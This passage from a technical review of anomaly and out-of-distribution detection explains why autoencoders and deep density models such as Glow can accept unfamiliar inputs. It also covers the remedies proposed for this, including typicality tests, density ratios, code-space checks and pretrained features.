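Cranes and jeeps caused the clearest drop. Unlike the training negatives, they don't fly, but they come from the same image collection as the eagles and airliners. The two larger networks did better on the CIFAR-10 images, even though these had a much lower resolution. A new kind of object was apparently harder for these networks than a change in image quality, while the smallest network did worse on both.

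The cranes and jeeps weren't entirely new to the detectors, because their networks were pretrained on ImageNet. Lau and colleagues point out that these classes still had lower scores than the CIFAR-10 ones. A classifier therefore won't necessarily reject an object just because its network was pretrained on images of it.

The study has no ordinary binary classifier for comparison, so it can't show whether the enclosing design helped with the unfamiliar classes. It also uses the same three flying classes as negatives throughout. Given Hempstalk and Frank's findings, replacing some of the birds with a few land vehicles might have helped more with jeeps and cranes than changing the classifier. One could test this by training both an enclosing and an ordinary classifier on the same number of negatives, first from three classes and then from thirty.

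## Autoencoders and density models that accept unfamiliar inputs

Outlier exposure and DROCC both give a network examples to reject during training. Many one-class methods have no such examples and assume that a good model of the target class will give unfamiliar inputs bad scores. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) illustrates this with an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits. It should copy a picture of a shoe poorly, and the large error would mark the shoe as an outlier. But even an autoencoder with a very narrow layer copies some strange inputs perfectly.

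### A linear autoencoder with one direction

Suppose that targets have two measurements that are always nearly equal, so they lie close to the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1), and that none is more than 10 from the origin. A linear autoencoder that keeps a single number learns to project each input onto that line:

g(x) = ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (x₁ + x₂)/2)

| Input | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
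| (3, 2.8), an ordinary target | (2.9, 2.9) | 0.02 |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| (100, 100) | (100, 100) | 0 |

With a threshold of, say, 0.1, the autoencoder rejects (1, −1) but accepts (100, 100), which is about 14 times as far out as any target. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because (100, 100) has a smaller error than the ordinary target. The error measures only the distance from the line, so moving an input along the line doesn't change its error.

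Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove the general version, building on results from the 1980s. A fully trained linear autoencoder keeps the d directions in which the data vary most, just as principal component analysis does. Let the columns of V be these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, so that VᵀV is the identity matrix. The network reconstructs a centred input x, written as a row, as xVVᵀ. Now take any list c of d numbers and form the input a = cVᵀ. Its reconstruction is

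aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

so its error is exactly zero. Nothing limits the size of c. By starting at the outer edge of the projected training data and moving outwards, one can find an input with zero error as far as one likes from every training example.

### Nonlinear networks

A ReLU unit can switch off, which may close the accepted region on one side. Suppose the targets lie on the diagonal between (−5, −5) and (5, 5), and the network has one hidden unit, h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 10), and outputs (h − 10)/2 for both measurements. It copies every target exactly. At (−100, −100) the unit is off and the output stays at (−5, −5), so the squared error is 18,050. At (100, 100) the unit is on, as it is for the targets, so the network copies this point too and the error is zero. Bouman and Heskes use a similar example to show that ReLU autoencoders can fail in the same way as linear ones.

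Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU classifiers rests on the same property, that far enough along any ray the network becomes a fixed linear function. But the condition for failure is stricter for an autoencoder, because a classifier becomes certain as long as its class scores move apart, while a perfect copy requires exactly the right slope. A network that reproduced 99% of the distance along the ray would be off by 0.1 at a distance of 10 and by 10 at a distance of 1,000. Bouman and Heskes acknowledge that such a mismatch may limit how far the region of low error extends.

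One study trained small autoencoders on artificial data with two measurements per example and mapped the reconstruction error across the plane. With ReLU units and a single cluster of targets, the error in one region well outside the data was lower than in much of the cluster. With two clusters, the error was also low in a region between them. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs of either sign, did better. With a single cluster, the region of low error ended roughly where the data did, but with two clusters, a strip of fairly low error crossed the gap. Deep networks are also harder to train with sigmoid units, which is one reason most engineers use ReLUs.

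Bouman and Heskes then trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7. To look for strange images with low error, they picked points in the code space, decoded each into an image, and passed it through the full autoencoder. One image that resembled none of the three digits had an error of 0.014, while the smallest error on any training digit was 8.47. In a network trained on 0s and 1s, a mixture of the two digits had an error of 0.022, while every training digit had an error of at least 1.61.

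The size of these gaps is partly an artefact of the method. Two numbers can't capture all the detail of a real handwritten digit, so real digits always have a sizeable error, while an image from the network's own decoder contains only detail that the decoder can draw. The experiment proves that badly misclassified images exist, but not that a camera would produce one. Some images found this way were also legitimate, such as the slanted 1s in a region of the second network that had low error but few training examples. A user would probably want to accept those.

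The failures also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting values, and some regions of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. Someone who has only target images can't tell from the errors on those images whether a particular network has the problem. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for strange inputs with low error before using an autoencoder, and using an optimisation method for the search when the code is too large to map by hand.

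### Why the solvent autoencoder rejected carbohydrates

The autoencoder in the 2020 solvent study still rejected carbohydrates. Its narrow layer holds five numbers, and its last layer builds the full spectrum from ten. Ignoring any output activation function, every spectrum it can produce is one fixed curve plus a weighted sum of ten others, all learned from solvents. Sugars have peaks where these solvents have little signal, so the curves probably can't reproduce them.

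The large number of readings also helps. If an input departs from the targets in a random direction, a linear autoencoder that keeps 5 of 2,470 directions reproduces on average 5/2,470, or 0.2%, of the squared length of that departure, and the rest counts as error. Real spectra don't differ in random directions, since they share features such as a smooth background, but a substance would still need to match the solvents' peaks quite closely to have a small error.

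A spectrum with a familiar shape but an impossible intensity, the equivalent of (100, 100), might still pass unless the laboratory first rescales all spectra to the same height. The tests with carbohydrates didn't cover this case.

### Image models that prefer another data set

Reconstruction error isn't a probability, so a more principled approach might be to estimate the density of the target class directly and reject inputs where it is low. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this with three kinds of image model and studied one, called Glow, most closely. Glow is a flow, an invertible network that turns an image into a list of numbers that should follow a standard normal distribution. The density of the image is the density of that list multiplied by how much the network stretches the space around the image.

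They measured the result in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. Lower figures mean higher density.

| Training images | New images from the same collection | Images from another collection |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

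Both models gave higher densities to the unfamiliar images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value is about 3,300 bits per image. The model trained on CIFAR-10 typically gave an image of a house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a new CIFAR-10 image. A rule that rejects low-density images would therefore reject most of the target images before it rejected the house numbers.

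The other two kinds of model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, behaved the same way. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference, and the gap was present throughout training. A model trained on house numbers gave lower densities to photographs of objects, so the effect didn't work in reverse. Images of a single flat colour received the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits.

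### Simple images and small variances

A density model that fits the targets perfectly can still assign higher density, on average, to inputs from another source. If targets follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the logarithm of their density at x is −x²/2 plus a constant. The average of x² over targets is 1, so the first term averages −0.5. For inputs from a second source with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, x² averages 0.25 and the term averages −0.125. These inputs have a higher average log density because they tend to be closer to 0, where the model's density is highest.

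Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate version of this for flows whose stretching factor is the same for every image. It predicts a higher density for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, whatever the network's weights, because house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values but vary less in all three colour channels. When the researchers made images greyer, which reduces their variance, the density rose as predicted.

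Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the effect to the simplicity of the images. They started with images of random noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The density rose at every step. Across 12 collections of images, density was also closely related to how much an ordinary compression program could shrink the file. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between density and compressed size was below −0.9. Serrà and colleagues conclude that compressed size alone would perform about the same as density at detecting unfamiliar images. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods from diffusion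 models.

These two explanations are compatible, since greyer and smoother images tend to vary less and compress better. The simplicity explanation covers more cases, because Serrà and colleagues tested it on many more collections and did not assume a particular type of flow.

### High density and typical inputs

With many dimensions, the point of highest density can also be a point near which data almost never occur. In 1,000 dimensions, a standard normal distribution is densest at the origin, where its density is about 10²¹⁷ times that at a distance of 31.6. But a sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squared values that average 1 each, so the distance is usually close to √1,000, or 31.6. About 95% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the origin. The volume at these distances is so much larger than the volume near the origin that it outweighs the lower density.

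A density threshold would accept the origin as the most normal input of all. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore propose rejecting inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. Their test takes a batch of M inputs and calculates

| (1/M) · Σₘ (−log p(xₘ)) − H |

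where H is the average of −log p over the training data. It rejects the batch if the result exceeds a threshold, which they set using held-out targets.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, but only about 1% of batches of new CIFAR-10 images. It failed when familiar and unfamiliar images had similar densities. With a PixelCNN trained on images of clothing, it flagged only 1% of batches of 25 images of letters from the NotMNIST collection, fewer than the 5% of clothing batches it flagged by mistake. With Glow trained on photographs of faces, the densities of faces and CIFAR images overlapped so closely that no test based on density alone could have separated them reliably.

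The test also needs batches, which limits its use. A factory could test 25 items together if a whole shipment is suspect, but a waste laboratory has to classify each bottle separately.

### Density depends on how the input is expressed

All of these explanations treat the density at a point as a property of the input. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that it also depends on how the input is written down. Suppose that the natural logarithm of a concentration follows a standard normal distribution, and compare two concentrations:

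| Concentration | Density on the logarithmic scale | Density on the ordinary scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.054 | 0.399 |
| 2.72 | 0.242 | 0.089 |

The value 0.135 looks less likely on the logarithmic scale, while 2.72 looks less likely on the ordinary scale. Both columns are correct. Changing the scale from x to f(x) divides the density by |f′(x)|, which is how much f stretches the scale at x, so density rises where values move closer together and falls where they move apart.

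Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible change in how the data are represented can give the points almost any densities. For instance, replacing each measurement with its percentile makes the density the same everywhere, so no density threshold can separate outliers from normal inputs. With two or more measurements, such a change can even swap the densities of a normal input and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The typicality test has the same weakness because it also relies on density.

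They also construct a picture in which nearly all the pixels are shades of black and a few are white. The white pixels are about a thousand times rarer, but their range of colours is a thousandth the size, so their density is the same. A rule that flags low-density pixels therefore misses the white ones and flags a certain dark grey instead.

Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that nobody chooses a scale to fool a detector, but they reply that cameras and file formats already transform images in ways that nobody designed for detecting outliers. The more serious disagreement is about whether house numbers have any density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images. If that density is zero, no change of scale can raise it, and a perfect model would reject every house number. The failure would then come from errors in estimating the density, as other researchers argued around the same time. Le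 Lan and Dinh answer that even slight random noise in the images makes the density positive everywhere. Both sides could be partly right, since a real model has estimation errors and also spreads some density over every possible image.

### Deep one-class networks that collapse

Networks such as DeepSVDD, which pull the embeddings φ(x) of targets towards a centre c, can fail more completely. If every weight is zero, φ(x) is the same point for every input. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) points out that the loss is zero when c is that point. This is the lowest possible training loss, but the network ignores its input and accepts everything. With bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output, this can happen for any c, because the last layer's weights can be zero and its bias can equal c.

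DeepSVDD therefore leaves out bias terms and restricts the activation functions, since a unit stuck at a constant value can act as a bias. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposes two ways to lift these restrictions. One adds a penalty when the embeddings in a training batch vary too little, and the other injects noise during training. *Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection via Multi-Hypersphere Heterophilic Graph Learning* (2025) describes this kind of training as unstable without explicit constraints. Its method adds a contrastive loss that makes the embeddings point in different directions from the centre.

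Keeping the targets' embeddings apart prevents total collapse, but it doesn't push unfamiliar inputs away from them. DROCC's generated negatives come closer to doing that, because a network with a constant output can't separate them from the targets. In Goyal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, DROCC's AUROC averages 0.742 over the ten classes, against 0.648 for DeepSVDD and 0.594 for an autoencoder. DeepSVDD hadn't collapsed completely, or it would have scored 0.5, but its average only matched that of a one-class support vector machine. For birds and deer, simply measuring the distance to the nearest training image worked better than DROCC.

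### Checking the code as well as the error

In the linear example, the autoencoder could reject (100, 100) by also checking the number in its hidden layer, which is 100 for that input and at most about 7 for the targets. DD-SIMCA, the method used in food testing, does this with its second distance, and several neural methods apply the same idea. One adds a Mahalanobis distance in the hidden layer, and another, DAGMM, fits a mixture of normal distributions to the hidden-layer values.

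Goyal and colleagues compared DAGMM with a plain autoencoder on three medical and biological data sets. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Data set | Plain autoencoder | DAGMM | DeepSVDD | DROCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid disease | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Irregular heartbeat | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Abalone (shellfish) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

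Modelling the codes improved results greatly on one data set and slightly on another, but worsened them on the third. These methods assume that an outlier with a small error will have an unusual code. An outlier with a small error and an ordinary code must closely resemble something the decoder produces from ordinary codes, so checking both the error and the code should exclude inputs far out along a learned direction, but may not exclude mixtures of familiar classes. Bouman and Heskes warn that strange inputs often have codes close to those of normal data, as their mixture of 0 and 1 did.

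### Restricting what an autoencoder can reproduce

Memory autoencoders store a set of typical codes and decode from those, so even a strange input should come out looking like a target. According to Bouman and Heskes, this limits the reconstruction of strange inputs, but it also makes the network much worse at reproducing targets and harder to train. A larger error on targets narrows the gap between target and non-target errors, which the threshold depends on.

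The normalised autoencoder treats the reconstruction error e(x) as an energy and defines a density proportional to exp(−e(x)). Because a density must add up to 1 over all inputs, a low error in open space takes density away from the targets, so training raises the error there. Bouman and Heskes cite this as a method that controls errors outside the training data, which ordinary training leaves unconstrained. But it also turns the autoencoder into a density model, and Le Lan and Dinh showed that such models' rankings of inputs depend on how the inputs are expressed, so the same should be true here.

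Some researchers instead add noise to targets and train the autoencoder to return the clean version. Bouman and Heskes call the benchmark results promising but note that nobody has measured how much of the improvement comes from removing regions of low error outside the data. Noise represents only one kind of outlier. The denoising solvent autoencoder was also not clearly better than the plain one.

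### Comparing two densities

If simple images get high densities from any model, one can correct for it by comparing the target model with a general one. Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary image compressor as the general model and compute

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

with both terms in bits per dimension, where L(x) is the compressed size of the image. Suppose that a house number takes 2.4 bits under the target model and 1.9 under the compressor. Its score is 0.5. A target that takes 3.5 bits under the model and 4.0 under the compressor has a score of −0.5. The house number now looks more unusual, although its density is higher.

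The table gives the AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10, before and after the correction. PixelCNN++ is a later version of PixelCNN.

| Unfamiliar images | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 → 1.000 | 0.002 → 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 → 0.950 | 0.083 → 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 → 0.931 | 0.599 → 0.870 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.621 → 0.863 | 0.624 → 0.776 |
| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.582 → 0.736 | 0.526 → 0.535 |

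The correction works very well when the unfamiliar images are much simpler than the targets, but much less well on photographs of other objects. Even the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 overstates its performance, because Serrà and colleagues compared the unfamiliar images with the images used in training. By the same measure, new CIFAR-10 images, which are not outliers, scored 0.618.

An alternative is to train the second model on randomly altered targets, so that it learns the background of the images but not their subject. Serrà and colleagues note that this requires extra training and two additional settings, neither of which a compressor needs.

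Le Lan and Dinh see density ratios as more promising because changing the scale divides both densities by the same amount, which leaves the ratio unchanged. However, using a ratio requires an explicit guess about where outliers lie. Using a plain density threshold also involves a guess, which Steinwart and colleagues describe as assuming that outliers are spread evenly. Using a general-purpose compressor assumes that it describes outliers better than the target model does. That is reasonable for a house number, but less so for a photograph of an animal that CIFAR-10 leaves out.

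### Using pretrained features

The remaining option is to measure distance or density in the features of a network trained on a large, varied collection of images. If the features stay fixed, they can't collapse, and they may describe the subject of an image instead of its smoothness. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* builds on such features and tests them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, images of clothing, and images of manufacturing defects.

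This relies on pretraining having required the model to learn the differences that matter for the new task. CLIP's features worked well on ships but not on handwritten digits, and DINOv3's features placed modern fakes too close to real images for a one-class method to do well.

The WavLM speech detector's results on the 2021 recordings showed that fixed features don't protect against a change in the targets either. Le Lan and Dinh's argument also applies to pretrained features, since choosing a network means choosing how to represent the input.
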